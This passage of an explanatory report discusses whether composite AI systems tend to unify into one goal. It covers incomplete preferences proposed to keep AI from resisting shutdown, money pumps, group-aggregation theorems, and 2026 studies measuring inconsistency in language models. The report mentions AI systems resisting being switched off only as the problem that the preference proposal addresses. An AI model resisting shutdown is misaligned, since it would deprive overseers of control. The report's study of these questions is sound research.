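Wentworth and Lorell were responding to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist being switched off. A system with no preference between being switched off early and being switched off late has no reason to spend resources to bring about either. The proposal would fail if such systems tended to complete their preferences.

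Thornley replied in the comments that the result depends on a particular decision rule, under which David and John refuse any swap that either of them ranks lower, without looking ahead. He proposed a different rule, called Caprice. The agent rejects any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the remaining series.

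Under this rule, the agent never settles on something strictly worse than an option it has already turned down, as the stricter memory rule from the chair example requires. It also never settles on something strictly worse than an option it can still reach. If both pizza offers are certain, the pair can see that pepperoni is reachable, so it does not stay with mushroom. The pair needs no contract and still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

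Wentworth answered that the agent has to know which trades are coming. Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertain offers by treating each swap as a gamble over what might follow. In the pizza case, this reproduces John's threshold. If q is above one half, accepting anchovy in the hope of pepperoni is better for both men than staying with mushroom, so the rule excludes staying. If q is below one half, the men disagree, and the rule allows either choice.

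For a composite, though, Caprice has a drawback that matters less for one agent with mixed feelings. It rules out mushroom because pepperoni is reachable, but it lets the pair accept the anchovy pizza and stop there. John then gets 1 point instead of the 2 he would have had with his veto. The rule protects the group from results that all its members consider worse than another reachable one, but it does not protect individual members, such as a safety critic inside a composite AI system.

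Thornley also doubted that completing the preferences always helps. Suppose a short-sighted agent has no preference between options A and B, and its designer must fix which one it chooses. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. Whichever option the designer fixes, the agent has a 50% chance of ending with something worse than it could have had. A commitment can reduce that risk only if the designer knows which offers are more likely. Wentworth thought such examples depended on tiny worlds in which most trades never occur, and that richer worlds would offer more trades that the contract could include.

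### Petersen's theorems and Wentworth's objection

Sami Petersen proved a formal version of Thornley's position in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He distinguished two properties that people often conflate when they use the word "exploitable". An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to.

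Even an agent that looks no further than the next trade is safe by the first standard, provided that it knows what each option contains and its preferences have no cycle containing a strict preference. The second standard is harder to meet. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and may choose any that no other currently acceptable plan previously beat. He proved that agents using the rule are opportunistic whether they revise their plan at every step or reason backward from the end, and that the backward-reasoning version also works under uncertainty in general. The result is immediate for agents that stick to their first plan.

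He then asked whether a long history of choices would gradually complete the agent's preferences, a worry he called trammelling. He argued that if the agent knows its possible future offers and their probabilities, any narrowing of its choices happens when it first picks a plan. If it receives offers it had never considered, its choices can narrow later, but he proved a limit on how far. For example, if an agent can rank any two cars and any two holidays but cannot compare a car with a holiday, its choice between the best car and the best holiday stays open however many offers it receives.

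The limit assumes that options fall into separate groups like these, but David and John's pizzas don't. Both rank sausage first, so sausage is comparable with mushroom and with anchovy, although mushroom and anchovy are not comparable with each other. The same is true of a composite whose components all agree on a best option, so this theorem does not cover it.

Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen had moved the problem to the start, since the agent picks a plan at the beginning and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that picking an option differs from preferring it. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but the next day it may walk toward the water. A mule that strictly preferred hay would walk toward the hay on both days.

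They narrowed the dispute to how an agent would visibly behave. Wentworth wanted to know whether a capable agent using Petersen's rule would still refuse to spend resources on moving between options it cannot compare. Another commenter thought it would sometimes spend them. In the commenter's example, the agent chooses between A and B, and can later exchange B for an improved A. It must not settle for the original A, so the prospect of the later trade leads it to choose B, even though it cannot compare A and B. In his last reply to Wentworth, Petersen said that his results gave grounds for optimism but that he had yet to work out how an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions would behave.

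In a separate thread, someone argued that a builder who can make an agent that follows Petersen's rule can also make a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, often more simply, and that this second agent needs no such rule. This reason to unify depends on what is easiest to build, not on avoiding losses.

### When a coherent group must add up its members' goals

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 clarifies what Wentworth thought the agent had become once it chose a plan. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, all using the same probabilities. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

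If two gambles give every member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must value them equally. The group's valuation therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. Because the group maximises expected utility, it also values a 50–50 gamble between two outcomes at the average of their values. Its valuation must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

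The chair company's rates are a sum of this kind. If the price, quality and delivery services score an offer by its price, grade and wait, with price and wait as negative numbers, then the weights are 1, 10 and 2. David and John's randomised contract also has weights, matching those of a group that counts David's points twice and John's once. Mushroom then scores 4, and anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7, so this group would not mind how often David gives up his veto.

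More generally, if a group can randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats for every member maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Caprice and Petersen's rule both lead to such plans, which supports Wentworth's complaint. But the weights depend on the chosen plan, and the group may choose a plan with different weights the next time. Harsanyi's group has fixed weights because he assumed that the group as a whole is coherent, which is the point in dispute for composite systems. He also did not show what the weights should be. If the unanimity condition applies only when every member strictly prefers one option, one member can have all the weight.

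Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 how important shared beliefs are. Suppose the price and delivery services must decide whether to move the company's orders to an overseas supplier, and the result depends on whether dockworkers strike.

| | Strike | No strike | Service's estimate of a strike | Service's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price service | +2 | −3 | 80% | +1 |
| Delivery service | −3 | +2 | 20% | +1 |

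Both services recommend the move. With equal weights, however, their scores add up to −1 whether or not there is a strike, so a coherent group must overrule them both and refuse, whatever probability it gives to a strike. Different weights can remove the conflict in this example, but Mongin proved that when members' beliefs and values both differ enough, conflicts always remain in other choices. In that case, the only expected utility rankings that respect unanimity copy a single member's ranking.

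If the points were dollars, the company would lose $1 on a plan that both its services recommended, much as it lost money earlier by selling and buying delivery tickets at different odds. One way to prevent this loss without changing the services' objectives is to give them the same forecast. The price service would then recommend the move only if a strike is more than 60% likely, and the delivery service only if it is less than 40% likely, so they could never both recommend it. Composites built from copies of one model may already have similar beliefs, which would bring them closer to Harsanyi's conditions than a group of human specialists.

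### Does avoiding exploitation imply expected utility maximisation?

Both Harsanyi and Mongin assumed that the group ought to be coherent. The usual argument that advanced AI will be coherent is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to sure losses, and a sophisticated system will avoid such losses, so it will maximise expected utility. Thornley argued that no theorem shows that failing to maximise expected utility exposes an agent to sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, rests on four conditions, none of which concerns exploitation. Money-pump arguments are needed to connect those conditions to exploitation, and they rely on further assumptions. Thornley also pointed out that Gustafsson's pumps against violations of the three conditions other than completeness assume complete preferences, so an agent with incomplete preferences escapes those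 pumps too.

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales rejected each of the argument's premises. One of the four conditions is continuity, which roughly means that an agent will accept a gamble that includes even the worst outcome if the chance of it is small enough. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, a 1% risk or a 0.01% risk. That may be eccentric, but the person gets a lower risk of disaster for each penny, and nobody has found a way to turn the preference into a sure loss.

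Bales also doubted that advanced systems would avoid every exploitable pattern. Immunity to hypothetical exploiters has no value, and real ones can also use fraud, threats and better information, which work even on perfectly coherent agents. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and effort spent on consistency could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of the stock market. He observed that company boards still decide by majority vote, even though this can produce cyclic preferences. He concluded only that pressure against exploitation probably pushes advanced AI toward behaving like an expected utility maximiser, mostly in situations that it is likely to meet and where someone might actually exploit it. A builder who fixes the exploitable patterns that show up as losses in the company's invoices would get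 roughly this result.

His remaining objection develops Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, since one can give the highest utility to whatever the system does. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent looks money-pumped, but it maximises utility if it most wants a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and then an apple. The purchasing system that changes supplier every night would likewise maximise a utility function that rewards changing suppliers.

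Wentworth had rejected this conclusion when a reader raised it. He compared preferences to an electric field, in which moving a charge between two points takes the same energy by any path. Most imaginable fields lack that property, and in his view most imaginable patterns of trading likewise fit no utility function. He and Shah differ over what counts as an outcome. Wentworth counted what a system ends up with, such as pizzas, while Shah allows the utility function to cover the system's whole history, including each trade and its date.

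Grace replied to Shah that behaviour has to be judged together with what goes on inside the system, but this leaves open which outcomes count. For a composite, the buyer can settle that. The buyer here is a company that wants chairs and money and has no interest in changing suppliers for its own sake, so it can tell that the nightly changes are a loss. But this judgement depends on information about the buyer's goals that no coherence argument provides. Bales similarly concluded that expected utility theory gives informative predictions about advanced AI only after someone has independently narrowed down what the system might want.

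### The premises that carry the argument

A composite system can avoid exploitation with vetoes or a memory rule, so the need to avoid it does little to unify the system. The argument for a single goal needs Petersen's stronger standard, under which a system also takes every sure gain available to it. David and John's mushroom pizza leaves them worse off than they could have been, but no outsider profits from their loss, and earlier examples showed that such losses attract less attention than money pumps.

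Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a missed gain could still attract attention because a third party could design the contract and charge for it. They challenge economists to explain why, if markets have no representative agent, no one has become rich by arranging the missing contracts. In the chair example, this third party would be a vendor who offers to replace the company's unanimity rule with a single set of rates in exchange for a share of the savings. The offer is worth making only if the savings exceed the cost of working out those rates and persuading the finance and facilities departments to accept them.

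A company can capture every available gain without giving its services a single goal. It can plan each purchase well and weigh price, quality and delivery differently on the next. It needs fixed weights only if it wants consistency across all its purchases or finds them easier to maintain than a planning rule. The services must also work from the same forecasts. If these conditions hold, Harsanyi's theorem applies and the system maximises one weighted sum.

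The services can still differ, because the orchestrator can apply the weights. The quality service still grades chairs and reports bad ones, but it can no longer block the purchase. Similarly, a safety critic could not stop a plan whose other benefits were large enough.

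## Tests of consistency and exploitability in language models

Harsanyi's theorem applies to the chair company only if its price, quality and delivery services work from the same forecasts. A company that runs all three on copies of one language model might assume that they do. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested how consistent a single model's answers to related questions were, and found contradictions even on simple questions.

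### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee, whatever happened, by betting against them. They treated each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and let the bettor buy or sell any mixture of tickets up to a total stake of one unit. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that this guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

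In one example, a model estimated a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys bets on the two narrow ranges, which are underpriced, and sells a bet on the wide one, which is overpriced.

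| Bet | Price | Return between −1 and 0 | Return between 0 and 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "between −1 and 0" | 0.4000 | +0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
| Buy "between 0 and 1" | 0.3833 | −0.3833 | +0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| Sell "between −1 and 1" | 0.8167 | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | +0.8167 |
| Total | | +0.0334 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 |

The bettor gains 0.0334 whatever the stock does. This takes three bets of one unit each, so the guaranteed profit is 0.01113 per unit staked.

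The same number measures how far the answers are from being coherent. If the model had put each of the two parts 0.01113 higher and the whole 0.01113 lower, the parts would have added up to the whole. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit always equals the smallest x for which changing each answer by at most x can make the whole set coherent. A profit of 0.2 therefore means that at least one probability is off by 20 percentage points or more.

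The measure can be calculated without knowing what the stock later did, so it is easy to apply, but it tests coherence rather than accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong. The guaranteed profit also depends on which questions are asked. Adding a question can raise it but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket, so figures from different sets of questions are not comparable.

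### Fifteen models in separate sessions

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, made up of two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025. For each one, they gave the model the previous 60 daily returns without the company's name. They divided the possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events those ranges can form, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, where the model had no access to the other questions or answers, to imitate a service that gets its questions from different users.

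Questioning a model in separate sessions also imitates a composite system whose components share no memory. For example, the chair company's price service and delivery service might each ask the same model how likely a late shipment is, and the model would answer each without access to the other exchange.

Across 15 models, the mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If the bettor had to pay a fee of half a percent of the stake, the guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B would have covered it on only 15 of the 100 stock-days. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the average profit was about 40 times that fee. Nobody could trade at these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar present the profits as a measure of inconsistency rather than as income.

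Accuracy varied much less. Brier scores, which measure accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), ranged only from 0.197 for the best model to 0.216 for the worst. The models' rankings on the two measures were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Because of this correlation, buyers who select models for accuracy will tend to get more consistent ones, even without exploiters. But these models differed by about 10% in accuracy and a hundredfold in consistency, so a buyer who compared accuracy alone could miss the difference in consistency. Newer models were not more consistent, either. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, was more consistent than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for their follow-up experiments after noticing its consistency in earlier trials, so those results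 describe the most consistent of the 15 models and may not apply to the others.

In those experiments, questions with more logical connections produced more contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B two stocks and added 16 questions about both at once, such as the chance that both fall sharply, a bettor's guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024 on average. Because a larger set of questions gives the bettor more possible bets, they also compared sets of equal size that differed in whether the questions about both stocks added up to a question about one of them. The linked sets were still less coherent, by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for two days. A composite system that plans purchases constantly faces linked questions, because the chance of a late order depends on the chance of a strike, a storm and a full warehouse.

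Irrelevant remarks did more damage, in some cases raising the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The most harmful was a remark that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Optimism about the stock also had a large effect, and even a mention that the person had drunk coffee that morning had a measurable one. Some additions that looked useful also made the answers less consistent, including a headline about the company and instructions to count past returns and start from the resulting frequencies. Supplying the counted frequencies made the answers more consistent.

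This result is a problem for composites, because builders deliberately give components different contexts. The quality service reads customer reviews and the price service reads invoices, so when both must answer the same question, each has different stray remarks in its context.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that simply putting all 14 questions into one query almost eliminated the contradictions, and what remained was about as small as rounding would cause. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were identical across all five runs. GPT-OSS-120B therefore contradicted itself predictably enough that a patient bettor could learn the pattern.

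The chair company could copy the remedy by sending every forecasting question to one shared service, which would answer related questions together and pass the results to the other three. This would remove the Dutch book over delivery tickets described earlier in the report. It would unify the system's forecasts, but the three services could still have different goals, so it would still count as a patch. It is unknown how well this would work on thousands of linked questions rather than 14 about one stock.

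### Preferences over goods and portfolios

Coherence requires consistent preferences as well as consistent beliefs, and the money pump on the chair order exploited preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models that act for a person based on a short description of that person's tastes. They asked the models the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

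The most a model says a traveller would pay for each of two flights should agree with its answer about what price change would make them equally good. Suppose, in an invented example, the model puts her maximum at $400 for a morning flight and $450 for an evening flight, and the tickets cost $300 and $330. The morning flight leaves her $100 better off and the evening flight $120, so the evening ticket would have to rise by $20 for the flights to be equally good. If the model instead says the evening ticket would have to become $15 cheaper, its two answers favour different flights.

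In a composite system, disagreement between components can become a money pump. Suppose one component appraises single items, another compares offers, and either can approve a change of booking. A broker can get the appraiser to approve paying almost $20 to move the traveller to the evening flight, then get the comparer to approve paying almost $15 to move her back.

Ford and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, asking each question 15 times in separate calls to average out chance variation. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one set of dollar values could explain all the average answers. Even the best-fitting values missed by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, which may partly explain their larger errors.

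Outright reversals were much rarer. The two kinds of question gave detectably different dollar amounts in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model, but the answers clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six comparisons out of 48. A broker would therefore only occasionally find an inconsistency that allowed a pump of the kind above. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so the results do not show that a company would do better with human buyers.

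Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more order when they asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, and the model had to answer with a single letter. For seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster could read the internal scores behind the choice directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

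The models always favoured a portfolio over one with a lower return and higher risk. Their preferences also rarely formed cycles. On a transitivity scale where 1 means that no tested chain of preferences formed a cycle, eleven models scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

Features that should not matter influenced the models' choices. When offered the same portfolio twice, under the letters A and B, most models strongly favoured one letter. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide a close choice. When models chose between two portfolios, adding a third that was plainly worse than one of them also changed the strength of their preference between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no such effect, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

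A seller could exploit this weakness without running a money pump. If Cedar and Birch are nearly tied, Cedar could list a second chair that nobody would want, to shift the odds in its favor. Buchanan and Foster note that a shift in strength of preference changes the choice only when the options are nearly tied, which limits how much a seller can earn from such a decoy.

All twelve models also avoided risk, but to degrees that differed almost fourfold. Two services that run on models from different companies may therefore make conflicting decisions about a risky supplier, even if the chair company gives them identical instructions. The conflict would be an unintended result of the choice of vendor.

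### Rankings that appear when answers are averaged

Buchanan and Foster obtained the high transitivity scores after showing every menu in both orders and combining the results before checking for cycles, which cancels the models' bias toward one letter. An orchestrator that asks each question only once does not cancel this bias.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examined what happens without it. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or the sanctity of a religious site, and asked which violation was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. They then checked whether any ranking of the principles could account for the choices in each set.

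In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more likely answer on every pair. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test that required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order in which the stories were presented changed either the ranking or the cycles that prevented one.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have an orderly set of moral priorities, and the four rankings were almost the same. For three of these models, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. An invented example shows how this can happen. Each figure is the probability that a model picks the first option of a pair.

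| Pair | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B against C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| A against C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

The model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in the original order, and all three preferences flip in the reversed order. Averaging the results from both orders removes the cycle and ranks A first, B second, and C third.

Wasson and colleagues treat such a ranking as an illusion, and they are right if the question is whether a model has moral priorities. A builder is more concerned with whether the system can be exploited. If the chair company's orchestrator put every comparison to a service in both orders and acted on the average, a broker who saw only the averaged choices would have less to exploit. The consistent ranking would come from the orchestrator's procedure, and the service itself would remain as erratic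 as before. This is another way for choices to look consistent from outside without a shared objective.

The portfolio study and the moral study both measured the model's first output, before it had reasoned. Models that reason before answering can reach different conclusions, and most products that act on someone's behalf in late 2026 use models that reason first. The results therefore describe models' immediate answers better than their reasoned ones.

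### Whether consistency rises with scale

If models become more consistent as they improve, composites built from them may lose some of their contradictions without anyone repairing them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued that models were becoming more consistent in this way. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better and were less often circular. They pooled answers over different framings before fitting the utilities, so Wasson and colleagues' criticism of averaging applies to their test. The criticism does not refute the trend with size, because a larger model's pooled answers could still be more orderly than a smaller one's, but it weakens the inference from an orderly average to values inside the model.

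Buchanan and Foster's sample includes two pairs of models that differ mainly in size: Qwen 3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion. In both pairs, the larger model had fewer cycles but reacted more to the addition of a worthless third option. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that one kind of consistency can improve while another gets worse, so the question may have no single answer.

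In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a capable model, when it fails, steadily pursues the wrong thing or does something different each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same task and split its error into bias, the error in the model's average answer, and variance, the scatter of individual answers around that average. They measured incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

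A model can become much more reliable and also more "incoherent" when incoherence is measured as the share of error due to variance. For example, consider a question with four options, of which A is correct, scored by squared error, one of the versions tested. A model that answers B every time has a variance share of zero. A model that picks A 40% of the time and each other option 20% of the time has an error of 1.2, of which 0.48 is bias and 0.72 is variance, so its share is 60%. A better model that picks A 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly has an error of only 0.2, but 0.187 of that is variance, so its share is 93%.

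Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This held even when they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. In a separate toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned where to go sooner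 than they learned to move there steadily.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add a theoretical argument that optimising one fixed objective is a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complex system can behave, so nobody should expect it without considerable effort. Wentworth similarly argued that most imaginable patterns of trading fit no utility function. This is a weak reason for confidence, though, because developers do put in considerable effort, and any precisely specified behaviour is a vanishingly small fraction of the possibilities.

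The forum writer RobertM soon complained in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical definition of incoherence was uninteresting and that the paper and its publicity blurred that definition with the ordinary meaning of the word. In a comment below the post, one of the paper's authors largely accepted the second point and said that a name like "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications and promised a revision. A later version uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

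Other critics questioned the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would predict the same results, which would leave the conclusion unsupported. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about long reasoning but objects that the variance share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The four-option example above also shows that the variance share can rise from 60% to 93% simply because a model improves, so a larger share is poor evidence that a model has become more of a mess in the everyday sense.

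### Why variation between runs is not exploitability

The hot-mess measure and the Dutch-book measure are both called measures of "incoherence", but a system can score badly on one and perfectly on the other. The chair company's original purchasing rule gives the same answer every time, so it has no variance, yet a broker can still take money from it indefinitely, and its predictability makes this easier. GPT-OSS-120B comes close to this case because it gives identical answers when a question is repeated but contradicts itself between questions.

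Variation in a model's output need not give anyone a way to profit. A programming assistant that breaks a different test on each attempt wastes its owner's time, but no one can make money from that variation by trading, so outsiders have no reason to look for it. Measuring the loss also requires knowing the right answer, whereas a bettor looking for a Dutch book needs only the prices.

Variation between runs becomes exploitable when separate runs make commitments about the same thing at the same time. If one component acts on a run that puts the chance of a late delivery at 20% and another acts on a run that puts it at 30%, a trader can repeat the earlier Dutch book by buying bets on late delivery from the first and selling them to the second. The variation would be harmless noise within one component, but in the composite it creates a price difference between components.

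Builders can easily reduce a model's variance by averaging its answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for forecasts and appraisals, which are easy to repeat. Hägele and colleagues point out that it is impractical for a series of actions in the world, because the system usually can't start over.

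### Training a model against an arbitrageur

Developers could also repair the model itself. In August 2026, Andrews proposed using theorems like de Finetti's to score models without knowing the right answers, and to penalise inconsistency during training. He also draws on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about when a series of purchases could come from one utility function, so his proposal covers choices as well as beliefs. He reports no training experiments. In 2025, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper had already proposed repairs for Dutch books and money pumps in language models.

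Dragonevskiy (2026) ran the training experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint that no outside expert has reviewed. He used language models as referees to look for weaknesses, and acknowledges that this does not replace expert review. He wrote down his criteria for success before each main experiment, but kept them in his own files rather than in a public registry.

Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect contradictions in any model that learns to predict text. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 60% write formally, and of those who deny it, 60% write informally. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked formally and 0.4 when asked informally. A trader who buys a ticket on the claim at 40 cents and sells one at 60 cents makes 20 cents whether or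 not the claim is true. More data will not remove the contradiction, because the model has learned the data correctly. Dragonevskiy grants that style is evidence about who wrote a text. But it is no evidence about the claim when the person asking simply chose the style, and a model trained on text alone never learns which situation it is in.

His measurements on four small models partly fit this account. He had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit within a single question format fell below 0.05, and it did for every model. The contradictions appeared between formats. When he asked about the same claims in Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions, the mean guaranteed profit was 0.151 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 for one with 3 billion and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. The 7-billion model was almost perfectly consistent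 about capital cities but very inconsistent about mountain heights and river lengths, which it did not know well. He found this pattern after the planned test had failed, so it deserves less weight than a confirmed prediction.

He then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against an arbitrageur. In each round, the model gives probabilities for a claim, its negation and the same claim in another format, and the arbitrageur calculates the most profitable pair of bets. If the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.2, for instance, selling bets on both earns 0.1 per unit staked. Training adds that profit to the model's error score, so the next adjustment makes the bet less profitable.

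In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the median profit on negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model he trained on facts alone. But in two of the four runs, profit fell because the model's answers stopped tracking the truth, and accuracy on chains of reasoning fell to chance. Across the runs, he identified two ways a model could collapse. It could assign 0.5 to everything, which no logical bet can exploit, or it could give extreme answers that agreed with one another but no longer matched the facts.

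He therefore added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims whose truth he knew and repeated the experiment with ten runs per version. He later trained a version with the penalty but no arbitrageur to find out which part produced the result.

| Training | Claim and negation, median profit | Same claim in two formats, mean profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
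| Facts and penalty for wrong probabilities | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, penalty and arbitrageur | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Eight of the ten runs with both the penalty and the arbitrageur stayed healthy, and their accuracy on facts matched that of the models trained on facts alone. The penalty explains part of the gain on negation, but only the arbitrageur reduced the contradictions between formats. Training on facts alone made both kinds of contradiction slightly worse, so tuning each component for its own task without checking the components against one another may make a composite system less consistent. In another test, a small network replaced the arbitrageur and had to learn which bets were sound. The share of its stakes placed on genuine opportunities rose from about half to about 75%, which suggests that nobody needs to list all the possible contradictions beforehand.

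The method also worked on a second family of models, but it had more problems with larger ones. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the profit on negation fell to zero, but one of four runs collapsed, and the experiment failed three of Dragonevskiy's own criteria. A small follow-up with different settings avoided the collapse.

The 7-billion model also revealed a flaw in the measure. Before any training, it had looked nearly coherent within a single format, but Dragonevskiy found that it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 to almost everything, including claims about invented objects for which it had no information. A model that gives 1 to a claim and 0 to its negation leaves no Dutch book, even if it has no information about the claim. Part of the apparent improvement with size was therefore overconfidence. A bettor who can wait for the facts would still win money from such a model on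 average, though not with certainty, and the Dutch-book measure cannot detect that loss. Competitors who take business from an overconfident system would push its builder to improve its calibration, which is a different repair from making it consistent.

### How much there is to gain

Dragonevskiy also tried a repair that needs no training, moving a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set after it has answered. He extends an older result to prove that this always lowers the total squared error, whatever turns out to be true. The gain can be small. In the stock example, moving 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 to 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 lowers the total squared error by about 0.0004 in every outcome, for instance from 0.5405 to 0.5401 if the return falls between −1 and 0. A builder who cares only about forecasting accuracy has a reason to make the repair if it is free, but not much reason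 to spend money on it.

Forcing a model's answers to be consistent takes little compute, but it gave uneven results. On claims paired with their negations, it raised the share of claims whose estimated probability was on the correct side of one half from 53% to 61%. On pairs of paraphrases, it lowered that share by about three percentage points because it moved some correct estimates to the wrong side.

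All of these repairs also have a limit. Checking that a large set of logically connected claims is fully coherent is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the set grows. Dragonevskiy grades arbitrageurs by how many claims they combine at a time. A builder can easily defend against one who combines only two or three, by checking every such combination. One who combines ten can find contradictions that the builder missed, but needs a much longer search. Because exploiters and builders both face this difficulty, the pressure should remove simple contradictions and leave complicated ones that would take too long to look for.

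### Consistent beliefs do not supply a goal

Most of these experiments concern beliefs, and all of them test single models. None joined several models under an orchestrator and measured what an exploiter could take from their joint decisions. The separate sessions approximate a composite's forecasts, because its components may well be copies of one model with no shared memory, but they don't reproduce the chair order, where the cycle came from how the orchestrator counted votes.

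Even perfect training against an arbitrageur who bets on beliefs would not change that cycle. If the services had identical, coherent forecasts for all three suppliers, they would vote as before because their priorities would still differ.

A shared set of trade-offs would remove the disagreement, and Buchanan and Foster show that developers can train one in. They fine-tuned an open model (adjusted its weights with further training) toward a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then matched the target closely. The chair company could in principle train its components to use its rates of $10 for a quality point and $2 for a day's wait. But it would have to supply those numbers, because an arbitrageur's profits show only that two components value a chair differently, at $17 and $21 for example. Any common value would end those profits, including one that suits the company badly.

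## Composite and single-agent systems compared on the same tasks

A composite system can lose ground to a unified rival even if nobody exploits it, by doing the same work worse or at a higher price. Shah predicted that integrated systems would overtake assembled ones, and researchers can now compare the two using language models. They usually call the composites multi-agent systems. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next.

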